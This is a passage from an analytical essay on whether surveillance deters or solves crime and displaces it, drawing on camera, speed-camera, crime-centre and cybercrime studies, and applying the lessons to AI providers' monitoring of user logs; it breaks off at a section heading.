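The Medellín study seems to contradict all this. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, examined 448 cameras the city installed between May 2013 and April 2015. Officials had picked 587 sites at once without ranking them, and permits and power connections largely determined which sites got cameras first. The researchers divided the surrounding areas into 70-by-70-metre squares and tracked monthly crime in each.

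In squares within 120 metres of a new camera, about as far as an operator could see clearly, crime fell by 19% compared with squares farther away. The fall was 24% in an earlier version of the study, which Alexandrie reviewed. Property crime fell by 17% and violent crime by 26%. Within 60 metres of a camera, total crime fell by 26%. Before installation, crime in these squares had followed the same trend as elsewhere.

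The number of operators stayed at 12 per shift as cameras were added, so each went from watching 32 cameras to watching 69. An operator's chance of seeing any given crime, already low, fell further. Arrests near the cameras did not rise. Gómez and colleagues also argue that the cameras were too new for courts to have used much of their footage. The researchers conclude that offenders held back because they thought the risk had gone up.

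The cameras raised offenders' estimate of *p* without raising the real *p* much. A bluff like this can deter as well as a real threat for as long as people believe it. For example, suppose the company with $50 million to gain and a $200 million penalty believes the risk is 30% when it is really 5%. It holds back because it expects a penalty of $60 million, which is more than it would gain.

The Medellín cameras may also have raised the real risk of being caught. The city could store footage for five years and gave it to investigators on request. Arrests stayed roughly level while crime fell by a fifth, so arrests per crime may have risen, but the estimate for arrests is too imprecise to be sure. There is good evidence that perceived risk matters, but it doesn't show that the real risk stayed the same.

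### Can a bluff last?

Offenders can find out whether a threat is real by committing offences or by talking to people who have. Piza and colleagues quote a San Francisco police inspector who thought the city's cameras deterred nobody once offenders "realized they weren't getting arrested". Conversely, Nagin and colleagues cite two studies in which an arrest led people to raise their estimate of the risk, an effect a scheme can't produce if it never catches anyone.

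The longest record of how deterrence fades comes from police crackdowns. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing defines a crackdown as a sudden and dramatic increase in police presence, penalties or threats of arrest, aimed at one offence or one place. Of 18 crackdowns that researchers had documented by 1990, 15 reduced offending at first. In most of the longer crackdowns, the effect soon began to shrink, sometimes while the extra police were still there. The most likely reason is that offenders overestimated the risk at first and then learned it was lower.

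Offenders can also be slow to learn that a threat has gone. In five of the cases, offending stayed lower after the crackdown ended, and in two of those the after-effect lasted longer than the crackdown. Police may therefore get more deterrence from short, unpredictable crackdowns than from one long one.

In Medellín the effect grew in the months after installation and had not faded by the end of the study, but the average square had been under a camera for only about ten months. In Newark, as described above, the one clear benefit was gone by the final years. Two cities are too few to show how long a bluff lasts. A bluff should last longer against rare offences, because a robber who offends every week will discover it sooner than someone who considers one large offence in a decade. No one seems to have tested this with cameras.

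### Automatic fines in New York

Speed cameras avoid the problem of the missing response because a computer automatically fines nearly every driver they catch. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) studied about 2,000 cameras that New York City switched on at different times between 2014 and 2023. It combined records of 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets, and compared places that already had cameras with places that did not yet have them.

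According to Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025), a summary of the study, collisions within 900 feet of intersections with cameras fell by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5%. Over the first seven months, collisions fell by a total of 30% and injuries by 16%. Tickets dropped sharply from the second month, as one would expect if drivers had learned where the cameras were and slowed down.

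In an article for Vital City, the researchers point out that a camera ticket costs a flat $50 and adds no points to a driver's licence, while a police ticket costs hundreds of dollars and adds at least three points. Suppose speeding down one street is worth $1 to a driver. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $300 police ticket costs 30 cents on average, so the driver still gains by speeding. A near-certain $50 camera ticket costs far more than the $1 gained.

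Other researchers have found smaller effects. Gao, Yang and colleagues studied the programme's expansion between 2019 and 2021 and estimated a 14% fall in crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025). Drivers in their study took about six months to change their behaviour, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior*. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, by Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), estimated a 15% fall in collisions at camera sites in England.

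These results may disagree less than they seem to. A 5% monthly fall compounds to 30% over seven months, so the New York study's headline figure of 30% probably describes the seventh month. If so, the average fall over the seven months would be about 18%. The study also covers only school-zone cameras in one city, and only collisions reported to the police.

Some drivers barely respond to cameras. Vital City describes "super-speeders" who collect hundreds of tickets, and for a rich driver $50 is a trivial price for getting somewhere faster. These drivers are almost certain to be caught, but the fine is too small to deter them. Others hide or fake their number plates, which brings their risk of being caught close to zero. Higher fines might deter the first group but not the second.

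### Planned theft and sudden violence

The model applies best to offenders who have time to compare options. Nagin and colleagues describe how burglars choose between houses on the same street by looking for an open door, a missing alarm, an alley behind the house or an empty property next door. A visible camera can also affect that choice, and if it makes one house look risky, the burglar loses little by leaving. This fits the 2019 review, in which cameras reduced property crime but did not reliably reduce violence.

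A man who has just been insulted in a bar doesn't weigh his options. He wants to hit one particular person now, and he may be drunk or fail to notice the camera. The gain feels large, while any penalty is months away. He could still respond to a police officer standing beside him, because the officer can physically stop him. Interrupting this kind of offence is therefore more promising than trying to deter it.

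Two of the results above don't fit a simple split between theft and violence. Violent crime fell by 26% in Medellín, more than property crime did. Medellín's police count robberies as property crime, so the 26% excludes them. Gómez and colleagues describe a city with about 400 street gangs, which tax local thieves and ban homicides in some areas. Some of the violence there is committed for business reasons, and whoever decides on it can take cameras into account. In Newark, where violence fell by 40% to 48% when the patrols were running, officers could arrive before an argument became a fight. Newark's figures for violence also included robberies and carjackings, which people often plan.

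Offenders who plan aren't always deterred either. Drug dealers work for profit and know their streets well, yet the Newark trial hardly affected them while it was running. Piza and colleagues offer two reasons. A dealer's chance of arrest on any one day is small, even if eventual arrest is likely. And a camera covers only a block or so, so a dealer can often get out of view by walking around the corner.

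## How often do recordings get an offender caught?

Recordings help police solve some crimes, but far fewer than you would expect from the number of cameras. On British railways, where cameras are unusually dense, officers found footage useful in 29% of cases. Researchers who compared similar cases or places with and without footage mostly found that footage raised the share of crimes solved by two to four percentage points, and some found no gain.

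### From crime to useful footage on British railways

*The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) gives figures for what happened to camera footage at each stage of an investigation. British Transport Police, which polices Great Britain's railways, recorded 251,195 crimes between 2011 and 2015. At the end of each investigation, a supervisor had to say whether camera footage had been useful and, if not, pick a reason from a list. The table shows the answers, which were missing for only 2% of crimes.

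| Reason footage did not help | Share of crimes lost | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No camera covered the place | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| Officers never requested the recording | 20.1% | 50.6% |
| The camera system was faulty | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| The system had recorded over the footage | 2.9% | 45.3% |
| Someone requested or retrieved the wrong images | 0.5% | 44.8% |
| The footage did not show the incident | 10.5% | 34.3% |
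| The images were too poor | 4.9% | 29.4% |

Officers had footage in 45% of cases, and it was useful in about two-thirds of those. Few cases lacked footage because equipment was broken or recordings had been overwritten, the failures that better technology would fix most easily. The second most common reason for missing footage was that nobody asked for it. If cameras covered the scene in all of those cases, officers left the recording unused in more than a quarter of the crimes that a camera might have shown.

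Some of those decisions were sensible. Police solved about a tenth of the crimes within three days, often because they caught the offender on the spot or the suspect confessed, and then had little need for video. But Ashby found that officers were more likely to obtain footage for serious crimes, even though it was no more likely to be useful in those cases. Many of the recordings that officers ignored in minor cases would probably have helped. He cites a small Swedish study in which investigators requested footage in only 20% of the cases where it existed.

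Footage also helped less when nobody knew exactly when the crime had happened. A driver who finds a car window broken after work can only say that it happened some time that day, so an officer has to search hours of video. This may be why footage from car parks was much less likely to be useful than footage from stations. The 2019 review found the largest fall in crime in car parks, so footage can be of little help to officers solving crimes even in places where cameras seem to prevent them well.

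The type of crime mattered even more. Footage was useful in 62% of robbery investigations but only 11% of drug investigations. Police usually discover a drug offence by searching someone, so they already know who the offender is.

### How much of the difference is due to the footage?

British Transport Police solved 55.7% of robberies when they had useful footage and 8.9% when they did not. Across all crimes, the difference was 25 percentage points. A crime counted as solved if a prosecutor, or a trained officer in minor cases, thought the evidence was strong enough to send a suspect to court.

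The footage probably caused only part of that difference. Supervisors already knew how a case had ended when they judged whether its footage had been useful, and a blurred picture of a man in a red jacket looks more useful if officers later find him. Cases with good footage may also have had better witnesses or more determined detectives. Ashby acknowledges that his data cannot show whether the solved cases would have gone unsolved without footage.

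A fairer comparison comes from the railways of New South Wales, Australia, where the operator runs about 11,000 cameras. *Does CCTV help police solve crime?* (Morgan and Dowling, 2019) examined 22,370 crimes there, leaving out those that police had discovered themselves or solved the same day. It matched each case in which police requested footage with one in which they did not, based on the type of offence, its seriousness, the time and the kind of place. Police solved 24.8% of the cases with a request and 21.0% of those without.

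The operator supplied footage for 89% of requests, and when it did, the gain was 4.5 points. If two-thirds of those recordings were useful, as in Britain, and the rest made no difference, the useful ones would have added about 7 points, far less than Ashby's 25.

Even the smaller figure may be too high, because an officer who asks for footage may be working harder on the case in other ways. Morgan and Dowling doubt that this explains the result. They matched cases on seriousness, which largely determines how hard police work on a case, and half of the requests came within a day of the crime, before a long investigation could have begun. They could not match on whether a witness had come forward, though, so the figure may still be too high.

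The gain was about 7 points for theft and for property damage, where the victim often doesn't know who did it. There was no clear gain for assaults overall, perhaps because victims can often identify their attackers. Footage did help with assaults between midnight and 6 am, when there are fewer witnesses.

### City cameras and crime centres

Railways are a favourable setting for catching offenders with recordings because a few companies own most of the cameras and have staff who retrieve footage for the police. City police often have neither advantage. Morgan and Dowling cite a study of San Francisco's street cameras in which detectives made 120 requests for footage over three years and charged someone in only six cases.

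*The effect of public surveillance cameras on crime clearance rates* (Jung and Wheeler, 2019) compared the share of crimes solved in Dallas before and after the city installed cameras, at different distances from each one. Near the cameras, that share rose by about two percentage points. The effect disappeared by 1,000 feet from a camera and was mostly limited to thefts.

Their model also estimates how many extra cases the cameras solved. For each theft near a camera, it estimates the chance that police would solve it with the camera and without. If those chances are 12% and 10%, the camera has added 0.02 of a solved case. Wheeler reports in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published* that these differences added up to fewer than 300 solved cases across more than 15,000 thefts. There were 329 cameras, so on average each one solved less than one extra theft in over a year. He doubts that any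 reasonable cost-benefit analysis could justify the cameras on these grounds.

In *How do close-circuit television cameras impact crimes and clearances?*, Robin, Peterson and Lawrence (2020) also found only limited evidence that cameras helped to solve crimes in Milwaukee. They compared intersections where police had installed cameras with similar intersections that had none. Police recorded more crime at the camera intersections after installation, probably because operators spotted incidents that nobody would have reported.

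A camera network may help catch more offenders if someone's job is to search it. Many American police forces have opened real-time crime centres, where staff combine camera feeds, licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and police databases. In Chicago, each centre has two officers, a supervisor and a civilian analyst. Twenty of the city's 23 police districts opened one at different times between 2017 and 2019. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2024) uses these staggered openings to compare districts that already had a centre with districts that did not.

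Arietti found that clearance rates rose, in relative terms, by 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime. Police in Chicago cleared about 40% of violent crimes and 16.5% of property crimes, so each increase is about two percentage points.

The increases for violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant when Arietti left out cases cleared "exceptionally", meaning that police knew who did it but couldn't arrest the person, for instance because the suspect had died. These cases made up almost half of the cleared violent crimes and about a quarter of the cleared property crimes. The 11% increase for all crime together remained significant, but that category includes drug and weapons offences, which police tend to solve in the act of discovering them. A centre that helped officers find more drug deals could raise the clearance rate without helping them solve any more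 of the crimes that victims report.

Arietti later joined a study of shootings in the same city, *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (Piza, Connealy and colleagues, 2025). It gave more weight to comparison cases that most resembled the shootings within range of a camera or a gunshot detector. Neither technology, alone or combined with the other, increased the chance that police would solve a shooting. Police solved nonfatal shootings more often where a crime centre was operating, but the study was not designed to test the centres, so this result is mainly a reason to run a proper trial.

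According to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, gunshot detectors generally bring police to the scene faster, but none of seven earlier evaluations found that they increased case clearance. An officer who arrives sooner still needs a witness, a suspect or usable evidence.

Studies of individual cases report much larger gains from crime centres, but the cases are rarely comparable. In Miami, violent crimes that the centre helped with had 66% higher odds of being solved, which would turn a 40% chance into about 53%. Barao and Mastroianni (2024) note in *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)* that the centre assisted with only 3% of violent crimes. If staff chose the more promising cases, the centre would look more effective than it was. The Miami researchers have since published a follow-up, *An Extended Impact Evaluation of Real-Time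 Crime Center (RTCC) Technologies* (Guerette, Przeszlowski and colleagues, 2025). Three of its six authors are Miami police officers who helped develop and maintain the centre, so a test by outsiders would still be valuable.

The Seattle Police Department (2026) reports that its officers are three times as likely to make an arrest when they work with the centre's analysts. That figure comes from 220,000 emergency responses, but the department doesn't mention in its announcement that it adjusted for the kinds of calls analysts join.

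Barao and Mastroianni's own study covers homicides and other shootings in Hartford, Connecticut. They attribute the centre's benefit mainly to analysts who found and examined video. After allowing for other differences, cases with video were 442% more likely to be solved. I would not attribute that whole increase to video, because a shooting on a busy street is likely to have both more cameras and more witnesses. The result is still consistent with the railway data, where much was lost because nobody looked for footage.

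### The same steps for an AI provider's log

A log of computing jobs or chatbot conversations helps only if the activity takes place on a service that keeps one, and software or a person flags it as suspicious. Someone who understands the activity then has to review the flag, and somebody has to act, for example by closing the account or calling the police.

Suppose that logs cover 90% of dangerous projects, that software flags 50% of those, that staff review 50% of the flagged projects and that they act on 60% of the ones they review. These rates are invented. Of 1,000 dangerous projects, 900 would leave a record, 450 would raise a flag, 225 would get a review and 135 would lead to action:

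0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.135, or 13.5%

No single step fails more than half the time, yet more than 85% of the projects go ahead. Extending the logs to every project would raise the share stopped only to 15%. Reviewing every flag instead would double the current share to 27%. That is above the 25% threshold at which the company in the earlier example would hold back, if it knew the real risk.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one describes the cases that got through the previous step. A provider's software might flag 90% of the dangerous requests in a test, but if the test requests are crude and the real users are careful, the correct rate for the formula could be much lower.

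Improving one step can also make another worse. If the software in the example caught all 900 logged projects but staff could still review only 225, the provider would act on the same 135. It might act on fewer, since more sensitive software usually raises more false alarms. Vital City cites a study which found that Chicago police took nearly two minutes longer to reach the scene when people reported shots after the city got gunshot detectors. The extra alerts may have kept officers busy elsewhere.

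Automatic flagging removes one weakness of cameras. On the railways, an officer had to think to request the footage, whereas an AI provider's software can check every conversation. Evidence can still go unused if nobody reads the flags. A cloud company that looks at its billing records only when the police ask has the same weakness as the railway, because an officer must think to request them.

Few providers publish the rates needed for this calculation, even in their reports on misuse. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, it gave no baseline. The referrals could therefore be nearly all of the cases that warranted one or a small fraction of them. OpenAI plans to start regular reports in early 2027.

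### A case that failed at the last step

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. The company banned the account. It also considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

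OpenAI had the record, its software flagged it, and the company considered how to respond, but the ban it chose was too weak. The attacker got round it with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police would have received a report about violent conversations eight months before the attack and would have had to decide what to do with it. What happens after a referral depends on further steps by the police, which the provider doesn't control.

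### What a record can do after the harm

A record that comes too late to stop an offence can still help identify who was responsible. For AI, this could mean finding out whose account produced a piece of malicious code, or which company trained a dangerous model. In the Canadian case, OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting and found the second account through the attacker's name. Ashby notes that camera footage can also clear an innocent suspect or expose a false report, though neither counts as solving a crime.

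How often recordings get an offender caught depends on how long they are kept. The railway operator in New South Wales keeps footage for 14 days, which is usually enough for a theft that the victim notices the same evening. But someone might misuse an AI model a year after its training run, when a log kept for 14 days would already have been deleted. Storing logs for five years, as Medellín does with its footage, would suit this case better.

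A record can support punishment only if the people seeking it can get it. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and its attorney general says the company refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A court may order the company to produce it, but that could take years, and the attacker can no longer be punished.

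Records also help show what went wrong. Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI said that it had changed its rules and that the same messages would now go to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). British Transport Police took a more systematic approach and required supervisors to give a reason whenever footage had not helped. Those reasons showed that unrequested recordings were a much bigger problem than broken cameras. An AI provider could likewise record the stage at which it missed each case. The lessons would be most useful for harms that recur, such as fraud or hacking, and least useful for a catastrophe too severe to endure twice.

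## Does surveillance move crime elsewhere?

Cameras rarely seem to move crime to nearby areas. Of 50 camera studies that tested for such movement, six found it, while 15 found that crime also fell in nearby areas without cameras. Most of these studies could only detect movement over a few streets, though, and a far larger police experiment in Bogotá suggests that they may have missed some of it. Online, where an offender can reach the next target in seconds, activity has often moved within days.

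### What can move

Displacement occurs when a preventive measure shifts crime to another place, time, target or method. Offenders can also switch to a different offence, or new offenders can replace the old ones. Sometimes a measure instead reduces crime in places or types of offence that it doesn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

The table gives examples of each kind of displacement. Most of the burglary examples follow a police guide, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Expect diffusion of benefits*. The reported cases come from a research review by CREST, a British centre that studies security threats.

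| What changes | If burglars were the offenders | Reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Place | They switch to another building | Offenders moved a short distance away from police patrols |
| Time | They break in during the evening instead of the day | Offenders waited for patrols that they thought were temporary to end |
| Target | They burgle houses instead of flats | After residents marked their property, burglary of homes fell but burglary of businesses rose |
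| Method | They pick locks instead of trying unlocked doors | Pirates changed tactics when guarding at sea increased |
| Offence | They turn to theft | After homes got better security, robbery and thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose |
| Offender | Someone else takes over after an arrest | After the port of Rotterdam tightened security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking |

Displacement doesn't make a measure a failure. A city where robbers all took up shoplifting would still be better off.

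### How researchers look for displacement

Researchers usually look for displacement by comparing a buffer zone, a ring of streets around the area with cameras, with places farther away that neither the cameras nor any displaced crime should affect. Armitage, Smyth and Pease did this in *Burnley CCTV Evaluation* for the town-centre scheme described earlier. Between 1994 and 1996, crime fell by 28% in the beats with cameras and by 3% in the adjoining beats, but rose by 9% in the rest of the police division. If offenders had simply moved to the adjoining beats, crime there should have risen by more than 9%.

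The apparent effect of the cameras also depends on the comparison area. Crime in the camera beats ended up 26% lower than if it had followed the trend in the adjoining beats, and 34% lower than if it had followed the trend farther out. A comparison with adjoining areas will underestimate a scheme's effect if the benefits spread there. It will overestimate the effect if crime moves there, because each displaced crime lowers the count in the camera area and raises it in the comparison area.

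The Burnley figures are weaker evidence of diffusion than they appear. Crime began to fall a month before the first camera went up, and fraud, which street cameras can't detect, also fell. Armitage and colleagues suggest that publicity had an early effect and that the cameras disrupted prolific offenders who commit many kinds of crime. An unrelated change in the town centre could also have produced this pattern.

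Buffer zones can also miss displacement. Suppose cameras prevent 50 crimes in one place, but 15 of them happen instead in a buffer zone that normally has 300 crimes a year. That would be 30% displacement, but a yearly count of 300 typically varies by about 17 in either direction through chance (the square root of 300), so nobody could be confident that the cameras had caused the increase. In an area with 3,000 crimes, the same 15 would add half a percent. A buffer zone count also leaves out burglaries displaced to another town, and a yearly total doesn't show whether offenders changed their hours or methods.

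### What the studies found

The count of six in 50 comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary of the 2019 review described earlier. Random noise should hide displacement and diffusion about equally often, so it can't easily explain why researchers found diffusion more than twice as often. But the count probably understates how often effective schemes displace crime, because many schemes in the review, especially in town centres, had no clear effect on crime and so had nothing to displace.

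*Does CCTV Displace Crime?* (Waples, Gill and Fisher, 2009) examined British camera schemes, most of which failed to reduce recorded crime. Of the six that reduced it, one showed possible displacement of crime overall. When particular offences moved, they went anywhere from just outside the cameras' view to hundreds of metres away. La Vigne evaluated cameras in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington and found no displacement in the places where trained staff watched a dense enough network to reduce crime.

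Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures, including cameras, that make particular places harder or riskier to offend in. They found signs of displacement in 26% of their tests and signs of diffusion in 27%. Where crime moved, less moved than the measures had prevented. Only 5% of the tests checked whether offenders had changed the time of their crimes, but 36% of those found that they had. Researchers may have checked mainly where they already suspected a shift, so the true rate could be lower.

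In CREST's review, 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement found some sign of it. That is 55%, compared with 12% in the camera review, partly because CREST counted any sign of displacement and included many studies of police patrols. Of the 33 studies that tried to measure diffusion, 30 found it, though neither count measures how much crime moved. CREST concludes that diffusion is the more likely outcome, but the comparison is unreliable because researchers who saw no diffusion may not have reported looking for it.

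### When benefits spread

After a wave of thefts in its car parks, the University of Surrey in England put a camera on a mast. Buildings blocked the camera's view of one of the four car parks. Over the following year, theft and vandalism across all four fell from 138 incidents to 65, and they fell as much in the unwatched car park as in the others. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing thinks offenders knew about the camera but not about its blind spot.

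The case illustrates diffusion well but is weak evidence for it. The guide gives no figures for car parks outside the university, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

Publicity may help the benefits of cameras spread. In one fleet of 80 buses in the north of England, only a few had cameras. The organisers took one of these buses round local schools and publicised the first arrests, and the benefits reached the whole fleet.

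This kind of diffusion depends on offenders overestimating the risk, so it can fade as they learn what the risk actually is. Drunk driving in Britain fell sharply when police first got the breathalyser, then rose again as drivers learned how rarely police stopped them.

### Bogotá's experiment with police patrols

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in Bogotá, the capital of Colombia. The city chose 756 of 1,919 high-crime streets at random and, for eight months, gave them 169 minutes of police patrol a day instead of 92. It also assigned 201 streets to receive better services, such as lighting and clean-ups, and some streets got both. The researchers tracked crime on nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

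Blattman and colleagues' best estimate is that the measures prevented only about 100 crimes on the chosen streets, while crime in the whole city rose by about 800, or 2%. The estimate is uncertain enough that the measures may not have raised crime at all, but the researchers can rule out a city-wide fall of more than 2% to 3%. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990, and violent crimes fell by an estimated 177. The fall in violence was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was. This fits the earlier distinction between planned theft, which a thief can commit somewhere else, and fights, which usually end when the quarrel does.

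These estimates can't be taken literally. If the measures prevented 100 crimes and the city still gained 800, other streets gained about 900. Police can hardly displace nine crimes for each one they prevent. But the experiment shows how easily a smaller study could miss displacement. An extra 900 crimes over 78,000 streets is about one for every 86 streets. Half of the earlier studies of policing at high-crime spots had fewer than 30 such spots in each group, and some looked for displacement only one or two blocks away.

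Patrols are also less constant than cameras. Even on Bogotá's treated streets, officers were present for only about 12% of the day, so a thief could wait for them to leave or see that they were not on the next street. Blattman and colleagues cite studies of round-the-clock police guards in London and Buenos Aires, neither of which found that crime moved nearby. A constantly watched camera may be more like those guards than like Bogotá's patrols, but no camera experiment as large as the one in Bogotá has tested this.

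### Why offenders often stay put

The deterrence model described earlier, in which an offence pays if B > p × S, can include the choice to move. An offender whom a camera has put off one target will move to the next-best one if

B₂ > p₂ × S + M

Here *B₂* is the gain from the alternative and *p₂* is the perceived risk there. *M* is the burden of moving, including the time it takes to find the new target and learn how to exploit it.

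Suppose a thief usually steals $100 worth of goods from cars at a station, until new cameras make that too risky. A car park across town offers goods worth $80, with an expected penalty of $30. If moving costs the thief $60 in time and travel, his total cost is $90 and he gives up. If moving costs $10, his total cost is $40 and he steals there instead.

For many street offenders, *M* is fairly high. They know mainly the areas around their homes, their work and the routes between them, and are less sure what they could steal or who might see them elsewhere. Sex workers in a London park told a researcher that they had stopped after a police crackdown because the obvious alternative was too far away. Drug dealers in another study didn't want to move into areas that other offenders controlled.

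Other places may also be much worse for offenders. Crime is concentrated in a small share of places because those places have something that offenders want, such as a crowded station or rows of unattended cars, and the next street may have neither. Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars and found that only 43% would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

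Partial displacement can look like failure if someone counts only the crimes that moved. After gates closed off the alleys behind a group of houses, burglars came in through the front more often, but total burglary still fell substantially.

### Card fraud after the chip

Payment cards are a good test of this explanation because a fraudster can switch from shops to websites without leaving home. Older cards held their data on a magnetic stripe that was easy to copy. In 2004, Britain introduced cards with a PIN and a chip that is much harder to copy. Figures from Electronic Payments International show how fraud losses on British cards changed, in millions of pounds. "Card not present" covers purchases made online, by phone or by post.

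| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 89.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 |
| Card not present | 150.8 | 183.2 | 212.7 | 290.5 | 328.4 |

Losses from face-to-face card fraud in British shops fell by about £146 million between 2004 and 2007, from £218.8 million to £73 million, while card-not-present fraud rose by about £140 million. Counterfeit card fraud fell at first, then rose again because criminals used copied British cards in countries without chip and PIN. Fraud abroad rose by 77% in 2007, to £207.6 million, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*.

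IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* points out that online shopping was growing fast, so some of the rise in online fraud that accompanied the fall in shop fraud would probably have happened without the chip. Nobody knows how much, but the growth in fraud abroad is hard to explain without displacement.

Total losses fell once the alternatives became harder to exploit too. *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK* (Electronic Payments International) reports that British card fraud fell by 28% in 2009, to £440.3 million. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that French card fraud fell in 2016 and 2017 after banks and shops adopted stronger online identity checks, reaching €5.40 for every €10,000 spent in 2017, the lowest rate since at least 2010. In Australia, cash machines got chip readers later than shops did, and counterfeiters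 kept using the machines until a deadline at the end of 2016, after which counterfeit fraud fell sharply.

The United States is an exception. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in online debit-card fraud after American banks began switching to chips in 2015. On the largest networks, this fraud rose from $14.30 to $16.90 per $10,000 spent in the two years before the switch, and by less than $2 in the two years after. One likely reason is that fraudsters could still pay with a copied magnetic stripe in some shops and usually didn't need a PIN to use a stolen card. American firms also had better online checks by then than firms in other countries had when those countries introduced chips.

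King's figures, which include credit cards, look more like displacement. Between 2015 and 2016, in-person fraud fell from $12.20 to $9.30 per $10,000 and remote fraud rose from $15.50 to $18.70. One year is too short to show a trend. An update from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City supports Hayashi's point that criminals could still commit fraud in person. In 2023, in-person debit fraud on the largest US networks was $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $1.00 for all cards in Australia.

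### Darknet markets after a closure

Darknet markets are hidden websites where people trade drugs, stolen card details and other illegal goods, mostly for Bitcoin. When one closes, a buyer can open an account on another that sells much the same things.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) traces what happened after 24 dark web markets closed between 2011 and 2019. Police raids closed nine, the owners of 12 ran off with their customers' money, and three closed voluntarily. Total trade across all markets recovered within nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Five days after a market closed, the number of its users trading on other markets was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to it.

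The median user who moved had traded about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as the median user who stopped. A closure can therefore deter many occasional customers while barely reducing the trade. The study identifies users from patterns in Bitcoin payments, a method that can count one person as several, but such errors would not explain why total trade recovered so fast.

### Attack-for-hire sites after police takedowns

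A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks to people without much technical skill, for as little as a few dollars a month. On 14 December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 sites came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The new addresses got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but recovered after about six weeks. Even that temporary effect may be overstated, because attacks often fall around Christmas.

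In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Police in several countries seized another 27 in December 2024, but Vu and colleagues' attack data end in June 2023 and so don't cover those seizures.

The seized businesses shrank, but the market recovered. Two big booters that had survived both rounds of seizures together accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites reported, and new small booters had opened. Crime was displaced from one offender to another, as customers who still wanted attacks bought them from other suppliers.

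Reducing demand may work better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts aimed at people searching for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

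### Closer substitutes, more displacement

Displacement grows as alternatives become closer substitutes, which brings *B₂* nearer to the original gain, and as they become easier to reach, which lowers *M*. A car thief may have to cross town to find a worse car park, whereas a darknet customer can find similar goods on another site the same evening. An AI developer who can rent the same chips from another cloud company may be more like the darknet customer.

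The rule also applies offline. Blattman and colleagues cite research in Mexico, where drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and an experiment in India, where drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. Both groups were already travelling, so a detour took little extra effort.

When offenders have one obvious alternative, police can wait for them there. On average, 66% of the darknet users who moved after a closure chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade. After police seized AlphaBay, then the largest market, many of its users moved to Hansa, unaware that Dutch police were monitoring its server. The National Crime Agency used a similar tactic around the 2022 takedown. Its fake booter sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months and showed a warning to anyone who registered.

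## Do findings about street crime apply to companies, states and AI models?

The findings apply best to large AI companies, which plan ahead, have a lot to lose and can't easily hide from a regulator. They apply less well to small developers that couldn't pay a large fine, attackers who don't fear punishment, and states that no court can punish. Factories, fishing boats and nuclear sites are closer parallels than street robbers, because monitoring them also means monitoring an organisation. Many of these organisations responded to monitoring, but some American cities cut pollution only on the days when a monitor was running, and Iran had cameras removed from its nuclear sites.

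### Whom could monitoring deter?

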